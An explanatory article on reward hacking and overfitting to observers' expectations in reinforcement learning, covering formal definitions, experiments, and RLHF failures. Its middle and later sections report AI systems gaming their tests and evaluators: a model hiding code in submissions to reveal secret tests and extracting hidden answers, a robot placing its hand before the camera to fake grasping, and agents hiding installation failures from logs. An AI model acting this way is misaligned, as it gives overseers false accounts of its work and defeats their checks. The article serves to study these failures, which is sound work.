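# Reward hacking and overfitting to human expectations: how an agent can balance a stated reward against what an observer expects

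## The stated reward, the person's goal and the person's expectation

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an artificial agent, such as a robot or the software that steers a car. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A designer has to write the rule that produces the rewards, and rarely manages to include everything they care about. The agent can therefore collect a lot of reward while doing badly at what the designer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

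Many agents also work where people can see them. A passenger or co-worker expects the agent to act in certain ways, and Gong and Zhang argue in *Explicable Policy Search* (2022) that an agent that ignores these expectations can lose people's trust and reduce the team's performance. Expectations give the agent a second guide to good behaviour, and sometimes a better one than the reward. But observers make mistakes too. They may not know that the road is icy, or that the robot handles ice well. An agent overfits to expectations when it matches them so closely that it reproduces these mistakes.

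### Markov decision processes

Most research on this problem describes a task as a Markov decision process, which Gong and Zhang write as a list of six items:

$$M = (S, A, T, r, \rho, \gamma)$$

$S$ is the set of states the world can be in (for a drone, its position and speed) and $A$ is the set of actions. The dynamics $T(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability that action $a$, taken in state $s$, leads to state $s'$. The reward function is $r$, and $\rho$ gives the probability of starting in each state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

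The last item, $\gamma$, is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of rewards more the further off they are. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 100 ten steps ahead counts for about 35 now. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that a smaller discount factor makes the agent favor immediate rewards more strongly.

A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. Each run under a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) notes that a computer can work out the best policy directly if it knows the dynamics and the reward, and if the states and actions are few enough to list in a table. Usually the dynamics are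 unknown, so the agent has to learn from experience.

The best policy depends on the dynamics as much as on the reward, and this causes much of the trouble with expectations. Take a robot that earns 10 for reaching a door and loses 1 for every step. It can take four steps along the edge of a stairwell or eight steps around it. On a dry floor, the short route is worth 6 and the long one 2 (leaving out discounting). Suppose a person watching believes the floor is slippery, with a one in ten chance that the robot will fall and lose 100. To her, the short route is worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 100 = −4.6, so she expects the robot to take the long one. She and the robot agree about every reward but disagree about what to do. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) showed in a randomized trial with 211 participants that such beliefs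 shape the feedback people give. They also point out how a learning agent can misread such a person. If the robot assumes that she understands the floor, it may conclude that she prefers longer routes.

### Told, wanted, predicted

The stated reward is what the agent has to maximize, the true objective is what the person wants from the agent, and the expectation is what the person predicts the agent will do. These are easy to confuse, but any two can agree while the third differs. A robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate most of these cases.

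Suppose a cleaning machine's stated reward increases with each gram of dust it picks up. Its owner wants a clean floor and expects the machine to clean it. But the policy that maximizes the reward may be to tip the dust out and collect it again. Here the owner's goal and expectation agree, but the reward conflicts with both.

If the machine is instead rewarded for a floor that is clean by seven in the morning, it may run at three. After a week the owner predicts this perfectly and lies awake waiting for it. The machine's behaviour now fits both the stated reward and her expectation, but it isn't what she wants.

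In the remaining case, the reward is sound and only the person's expectation is wrong. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018), a survey of work on robots whose behaviour people can interpret, gives an example in a small grid world. An observer expects the robot to go straight to its goal, but it takes a roundabout path because its arm sticks out and might hit the wall. The observer doesn't know about the arm, and would presumably endorse the detour if she did.

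Chakraborti and colleagues also use night-time vacuuming to show how close a preference can be to an expectation. "I don't want vacuuming while I am asleep" is a preference. "I don't expect the agent to be designed to vacuum at odd hours" is an expectation, and an agent could satisfy both by staying in its dock. They suggest that the distinction may not matter to the algorithm, since in either case the agent has to plan with a second model as well as its own. That seems right, but the distinction can still change what the agent does. If the owner has come to expect vacuuming at three in the morning but still doesn't want it, an agent that follows her expectation will keep vacuuming, while one that follows her preference will stop.

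When experimenters ask people to mark the behaviour they expected, some will instead mark the behaviour they would have liked. Chakraborti and colleagues consider two earlier experiments on expected plans noticeably open to this confusion, and the same concern applies to any method that learns from such answers.

Gong and Zhang's mathematics mixes the person's goal with her expectation from the start. They give the observer her own Markov decision process, with the same states, actions, starting conditions and discount factor as the agent's. Its dynamics are whatever she believes them to be, and its reward is her own, which may also differ from the agent's. Her expectation is the behaviour that would do well in this imagined version of the task. This assumes she predicts that the agent will do roughly what she would consider best. The assumption fits a hopeful passenger but not the vacuum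 owner who has learned to expect the worst, at least if the owner's reward function describes what she wants.

### The drone in heavy wind

Gong and Zhang introduce the problem with a drone that has to fly from a starting point to a destination. In good weather it flies almost straight, perhaps curving slightly because of mild disturbances in the air, and an observer who has seen it fly expects this. Then a heavy wind changes the drone's dynamics. The observer, who may be watching from indoors, doesn't know about the wind, so her belief about the dynamics stays the same.

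In this wind, the drone may be unable to fly as usual. Its two remaining ways to reach its destination are a wide curve, which is more efficient because it needs fewer sharp turns, and a zigzag, which stays closer to the straight line the observer expects and so will probably surprise her less.

The agent finds the zigzag only when it looks for behaviour that does tolerably well in the real wind and is also tolerably close to what she expects. The zigzag is neither the best policy in that wind nor the flight she predicted. Gong and Zhang therefore insist that the task goes beyond picking one of the two policies or mixing them, since a mixture of "fly the curve" and "fly straight" would not produce the zigzag.

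The paper's experiments use other tasks, so the claim that people would find the zigzag more expected is a guess. Someone could just as well think a zigzagging drone is broken. The zigzag also does not correct her false belief, since she still does not know about the wind and may send the drone out again in an hour.

### Putting a number on surprise

To search for such compromises an agent needs a measure of how far its behaviour lies from the expectation. The first step is to notice that the observer does not expect one exact trajectory. She finds some flights likely and others unlikely. Gong and Zhang model this with noisy rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. In the usual version, also called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an option rises exponentially with its value:

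$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta v_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta v_j}}$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of option $i$, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the person distinguishes better options from worse ones. With $\beta = 1$ and two routes worth 2 and 1, the better route gets 73% of the probability. If the gap in value grows to 3, the better route gets 95%. If the routes are equally good, each gets half.

The model is convenient, but Shaheen and colleagues collect reasons to distrust it. One is that it counts near-copies of an option separately. If five almost identical paths pass an obstacle on the left and one passes it on the right, all equally good, the formula puts five sixths of the probability on the left, while a person sees two choices. A more fundamental reason is that people often depart from the best action because they have a mistaken picture of the world and act sensibly within it, not because they choose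 randomly. Gong and Zhang address part of this problem by giving the observer her own model of the dynamics, so that noise has to account only for the remaining departures.

An observer's expectation is then a probability distribution over trajectories. The agent's policy produces another one. For either of them, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ comes from multiplying along the way:

$$p(\tau) = \rho(s_0) \prod_t T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

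The agent's version uses the real dynamics and the agent's policy, while the observer's version uses the dynamics she believes in and the policy she expects. The two versions can therefore differ in their dynamics, their policy or both. For example, even if the drone steered exactly as she expected, the wind would push it off the path she predicted.

Kullback-Leibler divergence is a standard measure of such a gap. For a distribution $p$ (what the agent does) and a distribution $q$ (what the observer expects) it is

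$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_\tau p(\tau) \ln \frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}$$

This is the average, over what the agent actually does, of the logarithm of how much more probable each trajectory is under the agent than under the expectation. Let the drone have just two kinds of flight, straight and curved, and let the observer expect them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If the drone flies each half of the time, the divergence is

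$$0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51$$

If the drone always flies the curve, the divergence rises to 2.30. If it flies straight nine times in ten, the divergence is zero. Even a drone that always flies straight gets 0.11, because the person expected a curve now and then. The divergence is zero only when the drone takes each path as often as she expects.

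Swapping $p$ and $q$ in the example changes the divergence from 0.51 to 0.37, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The divergence is infinite if the agent sometimes does something the observer thinks is impossible. Noisy rationality helps by giving every action some probability, but it does not help when the observer believes that the world itself cannot behave in a certain way. Gong and Zhang use the negative of the divergence to score explicability, the closeness of behaviour to expectation, and add this score to the stated reward with a weight.

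### When the reward or the expectation is wrong

Whether it is a good idea to add the stated reward and the person's expectation together depends on which of them is sound. A reward is sound if maximizing it in the real world achieves what the person wants. An expectation is sound if the behaviour the person predicts would achieve this in the real world. Each can be sound or unsound, so there are four combinations.

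If the stated reward and the person's expectation are both sound, the agent has little to decide. Several policies may serve the person equally well, and the agent can pick the one she will find least surprising.

When the reward is sound but the observer's expectation is faulty, as with the drone, the agent should follow the reward if meeting the expectation would be dangerous or sacrifice a lot of reward. If the loss would be small, it can do what the observer expects. Gong and Zhang tested their method on two simulated maps where the observer wrongly believed that the agent would slip on ice and cross sand easily. The agent took the icy route, against her expectation, on the map where sand could trap it, but crossed the sand on the map where doing so only added a penalty.

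Conforming to a person's expectations has a drawback that the stated reward does not measure. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016), an early paper on learning what people expect of a robot's plans, mentions that an agent that conforms to a wrong expectation, or reinforces it, can in the extreme case be deceiving the person. If the behaviour the person expects is impossible, Chakraborti and colleagues see communication as the only way left to reach common ground.

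Turn it round, and let the reward be faulty and the expectation sound. The vacuum cleaner that tips out its dust belongs here. Now the agent should do what the person expects and treat her surprise as evidence against the reward. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, build a theory on this idea. On their account a reward function is a means: the person has some outcome in mind and writes a reward that she believes will bring it about. The reward is misspecified if a policy that is optimal for it can fail to deliver. (By "expectations" they mean the outcomes the person is counting on, which is closer to the true objective than to a mere prediction.)

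These two conflicts look the same to the agent. In both, its reward favours one thing and its observer expects another, and the size of the disagreement doesn't indicate whether the reward or the observer is wrong. Unless the agent has other information about which is wrong, a fixed weight on the observer's expectation relative to the reward will be too high in some situations and too low in others.

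The worst case is when the reward and the expectation are both wrong, because they may then agree and nothing looks wrong. Mechergui and Sreedharan describe an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor has the switches mixed up. She writes a reward that makes the agent press the switch she believes is safe, and she expects it to do so. The agent presses that switch and ends up in the unsafe state. No weighting of reward against expectation could have prevented this, since the agent satisfies both by pressing the same switch. A better-written reward would not help either, because any reward that leads the real agent to safety looks to her as if it leads to the unsafe state.

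That last result depends on a detail of the set-up. Rewards attach to actions, and the agent cannot act after it reaches an end state, so the supervisor can only reward pressing a switch. If she could reward arrival in the safe state, the same reward would work under both the dynamics she imagines and the real ones. Her confusion about the dynamics does not change the outcome she wants, so Mechergui and Sreedharan ask the agent to look for a policy that achieves that outcome under the real dynamics, and to recognize when it cannot find one.

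## Reward hacking: following the stated reward too literally

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. People who play it usually try to finish fast and beat the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers used those points as the reward because they assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

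The score was a plausible choice of reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 stories about surprising AI behaviour, suggests that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the course had had no lagoon or the targets had been elsewhere. So the same reward can be harmless in one environment and faulty in another, and a designer can't tell which from the reward function alone.

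### Hackable and unhackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare two reward functions in the same environment: the true one and the stated one, which they call a proxy. Write $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ for the expected sum of discounted rewards that policy $\pi$ collects under each. The proxy is hackable if the agent has two policies available, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

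$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then increases the stated reward but leaves the person worse off. In CoastRunners, $\pi$ is racing to the finish and $\pi'$ is circling in the lagoon. The definition by Skalse and colleagues covers every such pair, even if $\pi'$ isn't the best policy for the stated reward, because training passes through many policies and may stop at any of them.

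The paper's example is a cleaning robot. The owner of a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen values each clean room equally, but she gives the robot a simpler reward that leaves something out. The table lists everything the robot could do, with the true value of each option and its score under two such rewards.

| Rooms cleaned | True value | Reward for attic and bedroom | Reward for attic only |
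|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic, bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Attic, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A reward that counts only the attic is hackable because it gives the robot 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner would prefer. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom omits the kitchen, so the robot may never clean it. But this reward is not hackable, because no set of rooms earns a higher reward than another while being worth less to the owner.

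Weighting rooms incorrectly in the reward can cause the same problem as leaving a room out. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, but the reward gives 1 for each. The robot will prefer cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, to cleaning only the kitchen, which is worth 3. If the kitchen is really worth only 2, the same reward is unhackable.

The reward for attic and bedroom, which looked safe in the table, becomes hackable once the robot can clean a room with some probability instead of always or never. For example, a policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten scores 0.9 under this reward and has a true value of 1.9. If the robot switches to always cleaning only the attic, its score rises to 1 but its true value falls to 1.

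Skalse and colleagues prove that this is bound to happen. If the agent can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The reason lies in how rewards add up:

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. A policy's value is the sum of these counts weighted by the rewards. Each policy is then a point whose coordinates are its counts, and each reward function has one direction in which value rises fastest. If that direction differs at all between the true reward and the proxy, some step raises one value and lowers the other, and an agent that can randomize freely can take that step.

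Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't rule out reward hacking, because the agent can still vary its policy in every direction. But if the list of policies is finite, the agent can only switch between those listed, and any true reward then has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", since it treats a tiny loss the same as a disaster. It also considers policies that score badly on the proxy but would greatly benefit the world, although training is unlikely to find them. For example, they note that an agent learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change in the process. Other researchers define hacking relative to a reference policy, or call a reward misspecified when it doesn't meet a person's expectations. Calling a reward hackable means only that an agent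 could hack it, so experiments are needed to find out how often training leads to hacking.

### What happened as agents grew more capable

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic experiments on reward hacking. They used four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting COVID-19 restrictions, dosing insulin for a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each task they wrote a true reward and one or more faulty proxies, with nine proxies in total. They trained agents on a proxy alone, then scored them by the true reward.

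The proxies had three kinds of flaw. Suppose a city wants short commutes and little hard acceleration. A *misweighted* reward includes both aims but penalizes acceleration too lightly. A reward with an *ontological* flaw uses a different measure of the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time. A reward with a *scope* flaw measures the right thing in too few places, such as only on the highway, so traffic jams move to side streets.

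Five of the nine proxies led to low true reward: one of the four with misweighting, three of the four with ontological flaws, and the only one with a flaw of scope. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a designer should worry more about measuring the wrong thing than about slightly wrong weights.

In one traffic task, an agent controlled a car that had to merge from a ramp onto a highway, and its reward was the average speed of all cars. Agents with small neural networks merged and slowed the traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp and stayed there. Average speed rose because the cars on the highway, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to brake. But the passengers in the stopped car got nowhere, and the average commute grew longer.

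In four of the five bad cases, this change came suddenly as Pan and colleagues made the network larger. A designer who had tested only the smaller agents would have had little warning. Other kinds of capability also mattered. In Riverraid, longer training first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one. Finer control over the cars' acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward.

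Pan and colleagues checked whether proxy rewards rose and fell with the true reward, and in most cases the two were strongly correlated even where hacking occurred. The correlation was higher early in training than late, so this check is most reassuring before the agent has become good at its task.

More capability did not always lower the true reward. Under another Riverraid proxy, which rewarded the agent for staying alive and not shooting, larger agents flew better and also earned more of the game's own points, the true reward in that test. Some of the bad results also depend on which reward the researchers chose to call true. In the insulin task, the larger agents gave more insulin and lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they judged it from the position of a patient who needed the cheapest treatment, but a richer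 patient might have called it a success.

### Rewards tuned to one learning algorithm

Pan and colleagues put flaws in their rewards on purpose. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched experts produce flawed rewards of their own. They use "overfitting" to mean that a designer adjusts a reward function until it works with one learning algorithm and thereby makes it worse for others. This meaning is unrelated to overfitting to what an observer expects.

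Let $M$ be the true measure of success, $D_1$ the algorithm and settings she used, and $D$ a wider range of them. Her reward $r_1$ is overfit to $D_1$ if there is another reward $r_2$ such that

$$E_{D_1}[M \mid r_1] > E_{D_1}[M \mid r_2] \quad \text{and} \quad E_{D}[M \mid r_1] < E_{D}[M \mid r_2]$$

The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The designer chooses four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Even with only four values to choose, the results depended heavily on the learning algorithm. With one reward function, the agent was not hungry for an average of about 46 steps per run using an algorithm called DDQN, and for almost none using A2C.

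Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to build the best agent they could. Twenty-two of them tried several reward functions and ended with one that was valid at least in the easy layouts. Of these 22, 15 had discarded a reward function that did far better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant discarded a reward function that yielded about 28 well-fed steps per run with DDQN and chose one that yielded about one such step in every five runs.

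In the same study, 16 of the 30 participants submitted rewards that failed to encode the task in some layout of the grid, so an agent that maximized them perfectly would do the wrong thing. Most participants had graded the four states from best to worst, but an agent maximizes the total reward over time. One participant gave 0.3 as partial credit for being hungry and not thirsty, which made the best policy to stand at the water and drink forever. That agent would be hacking its reward, as the boat did in the lagoon. The study covers a single toy task, though it's hard to see why people would do better on a complicated one.

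### Language-model agents and their tests

Large language models now work as coding agents. A developer describes a program and supplies automated tests, and the agent writes and revises code until the tests pass. An agent can exploit this reward even though each test gives a clear pass or fail. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that checking the final answer doesn't show whether the agent used a sound method or got the answer by luck or memorization. An agent with access to the files may also be able to rewrite the tests.

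*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured reward hacking on 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests combined the same features, as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining and grouping tables separately, while a hidden test would require both in one query. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their pass rates on the hidden ones were often much lower. In the worst tenth of runs, this gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size, though results varied widely around that trend. One agent, asked for a compiler, wrote a 2,900-line program that was a table of memorized test inputs.

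Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which overstates it. An agent that honestly tries to build a database but can't get the features to work together will also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. This may partly explain why stronger models had smaller gaps, the reverse of what Pan and colleagues found. The tasks also differ. In SpecBench, a program that really works gets full marks on both sets of tests, so a more able agent has less need of shortcuts. On the highway ramp, the agent had to block the car to get the best score, and a more able agent was better at discovering this.

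The most striking recent case comes from METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, which evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's "time horizon". As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* (2026) explains, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In this evaluation METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what was in the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate then depended almost entirely on how METR scored such runs:

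| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

When METR left out the cheating runs, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks, because the model had evidently cheated in every usable run of them. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's abilities. It also discloses that OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but says it changed no conclusions as a result.

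GPT-5.6 Sol was no longer learning during these tests, so strictly speaking it was not collecting a reward. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) separates such behaviour after training from hacks that a model learns during training, though the behaviour may often begin in training. In one of its examples, which involves no code, a customer-service model sends the rating link more often to friendly customers.

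Other tests found much less cheating. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, 38 of 2,912 runs by fourteen models (1.3%) contained an attempt to exploit the grading, and no attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. The model with the highest rate, 5.3%, was in the middle of the ranking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, a related model that did not have the same reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, treats this comparison as suggestive for one family of models and warns against pooling rates from tests that define and detect hacking differently. METR also believes that the wording of its instructions can change how much a model cheats.

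Language-model agents sometimes hack their tests, but how often they do so in ordinary work is much less certain. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) identifies the same gap and rates the evidence it reviewed on reward hacking as consistent but weak.

### Surprise as evidence of a hack

METR's definition of cheating includes strategies that the task disallows, as well as any exploit that replaces solving the task "within the expected evaluation constraints". "Expected" here means something like "required" rather than "predicted". A strategy is therefore not a hack just because the designer didn't foresee it, although the boat in the lagoon did surprise its designers.

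Good solutions also surprise people. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a stone on the fifth line in a position where players conventionally used only the third or fourth. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, one of its developers, recalling that shocked Go players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, which was what its developers wanted. The poker program Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of one or two hundred dollars. Top players had avoided such bets because they associated them with bad play, but many have since adopted them.

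People can also predict a reward hack, so surprise can't be what defines one. Anyone who has read about CoastRunners and trains the same agent on the same score will expect it to circle the lagoon, but expecting this doesn't make the agent any better at racing. For *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), researchers planted flaws in 21 text games to count how often language models exploited them, so they knew what the hacks would look like before any model played.

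Some hacks go unnoticed because the observer watches only the reward, which rises as expected. Dharna and colleagues report the experience of Jakob Foerster, who helped train teams of agents to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. The rewards were rising, and the researchers thought training was going as planned. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to leave the area where they could control their units. The game's built-in AI, a fairly competent player, then took over the fighting.

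Surprising behaviour is still some evidence of reward hacking. Pan and colleagues tested this by measuring how far other policies departed from a "trusted" policy, one that a person had checked and found acceptable. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, where guessing gives 50%. A detector that averaged the distance over a run scored 89% on one traffic task but only 45% on the COVID task. One that used the range of distances scored 88% on COVID and 57% on another traffic task. Distance from the trusted policy often revealed hacks, but no single way of measuring it worked well on every task.

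How much a surprise should worry the designer depends on how often good behaviour surprises her too. Take some invented numbers: one policy in twenty is a hack, hacks surprise her 80% of the time, and honest policies surprise her 20% of the time. After a surprise, the chance of a hack is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.2} \approx 0.17$$

That is more than three times what it was before, which is good reason to look more closely, but the policy is still probably fine. If the agent becomes so skilled that half of its honest policies surprise her, the figure drops to 8%. She will learn more by checking the result where she can, for example whether the boat finished the race or whether the database can answer a query the agent has never seen.

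## Overfitting to expectations: doing what looks right to the observer

A designer who finds a boat circling in a lagoon could ask people to judge the agent instead of relying on the game's score. Anyone watching would see that the boat wasn't racing. But people also misjudge what they see, and an agent that overfits to their expectations reproduces their mistakes and does worse on the true objective.

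"Overfitting to expectations" isn't a settled term. The word "overfitting" comes from statistics, where a model overfits if it reproduces the noise in its data along with the pattern. Researchers who study particular cases call them deceptive inflation, sophistry or sycophancy.

### Prediction and approval

The observer's idea of good behaviour can be a prediction of what the agent will do or a standard for judging what it has done. If she expects the drone to fly in a straight line, it would overfit to her prediction by fighting heavy wind to stay on that line until its battery ran out. An agent overfits to her approval when it produces whatever she will accept as correct, even if she didn't predict it. For example, someone who asks a language model to summarize a contract she hasn't read doesn't know what the summary will contain, but she will still decide whether it looks right.

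An agent can also match a prediction without earning approval, as when a vacuum cleaner runs at three in the morning and its owner has been lying awake expecting it. Whether the agent matches a prediction or gains approval, a false belief, such as one about the dynamics, can cause the harm. But the observer makes her prediction before the agent acts, while her approval depends on what she sees afterwards. The agent can therefore gain approval by changing what she sees without changing anything she cares about.

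### The same failure or opposite ones

If the observer's verdict is the reward, overfitting to her approval and reward hacking are the same thing. An agent that switches to a policy she rates higher but that serves her worse has hacked its reward under Skalse and colleagues' definition, and it has done so by matching her mistaken view of what is good.

If the designer writes the reward separately and treats the observer's view as another signal, reward hacking and overfitting to expectations are opposite errors. The boat followed its reward even though any observer would have objected, while the drone that fights the wind does what its observer expects, even though a reward for efficient flight would have served her better.

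In practice, the reward is often a copy of human judgement. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three things: whether an output is correct, how a person with limited time rates it, and the score an automatic stand-in gives it during training. Designers use the stand-in because people are too slow and expensive to rate every output. An agent can exploit the stand-in without fooling anyone. In one case Wen and colleagues cite, a model learned to score well on an automatic measure of summary quality by writing barely readable summaries. This was reward hacking, but a reader could reject the summaries at a glance. The agent overfits to people's approval only if people also approve of the outputs that exploit the stand-in, which is more likely when the stand-in has learned its weaknesses from them.

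### A claw in front of the camera

The best-known example comes from early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an agent on people's judgements of its behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks without a written reward. People watched pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better. A neural network learned a reward function $\hat r$ from their answers. It assumed noisy rationality, meaning that people were more likely to prefer a clip the higher its total predicted reward was compared with the other's. The agent trained to maximize $\hat r$ while people kept comparing new clips, usually taking three to five seconds per comparison.

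OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The evaluators saw the scene from a single viewpoint and could not easily judge depth.

The training steps suggest how this could happen. Early on, the hand moves more or less at random, and in some clips it drifts in front of the object. An evaluator prefers such a clip to one in which the hand is off to the side. The network raises $\hat r$ for hands in that position, so the agent puts its hand there more often, without needing to know that anyone is watching. A real grasp would earn no more reward than a hand in the right place on the screen, and it is much harder to learn.

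Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. This assumption suits slips such as pressing the wrong key, which favour each clip about equally often and so average out over many comparisons. But the camera's viewpoint consistently favoured the wrong clip, so more comparisons would only have reinforced the error. Christiano and colleagues also found that collecting feedback throughout training kept agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. This helps when the network predicts the evaluators' preferences poorly, but here it predicted them well enough.

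OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the image, which made depth easier to estimate. The learning algorithm didn't need to change because the problem was what the evaluators could see. Dharna and colleagues conclude more generally that when the reward comes from human perception, optimization can shape what the person sees instead of teaching the agent the intended skill.

Lang and Forré (2025) propose a different fix in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. If the designers know that the evaluator believes the robot is holding the object, they can treat her approval as approval of holding it. The agent then learns that grasping is good, even though the robot never grasped the object in the clip she praised. The proposal is theoretical and depends on knowing what the evaluator believes, which Lang and Forré suggest large AI models might help to work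 out.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happens

White lines would not have helped evaluators who could not see the hand at all. A person who lets an agent install software on her computer may see only a log of the results. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF teaches an agent in such cases.

In their model the agent knows the full state of the world, while the person sees only some observations. Let $s$ be what really happened in a run, $o(s)$ what she saw of it, and $G(s)$ its true value to her. She forms a belief $B(s' \mid o(s))$ about what might have happened and rates the run by its average value under that belief:

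$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s')$$

Write $J$ for a policy's average true value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ for how good it looks to her on average. If each state always produces the same observation, RLHF with unlimited comparisons selects the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$, which may not have the highest $J$. Her mistake about a single run is either an overestimate or an underestimate:

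$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\, G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

Lang and colleagues compare the policy that RLHF selects with the best policy by true value. The selected policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better to the human evaluator than the best policy does and makes her overestimate its value more on average. It shows *overjustification* if it makes her underestimate its value less than the best policy does but has a lower true value. Under the definition of deception they borrow, an agent deceives if it systematically creates false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, even if it doesn't intend to deceive.

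In their example, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The driver is worth 1 to the user, a working CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. Hiding a failure this way subtracts another 1, because the user dislikes hidden failures. A successful installation appears in the log either way. When the log mentions only the driver, she can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure.

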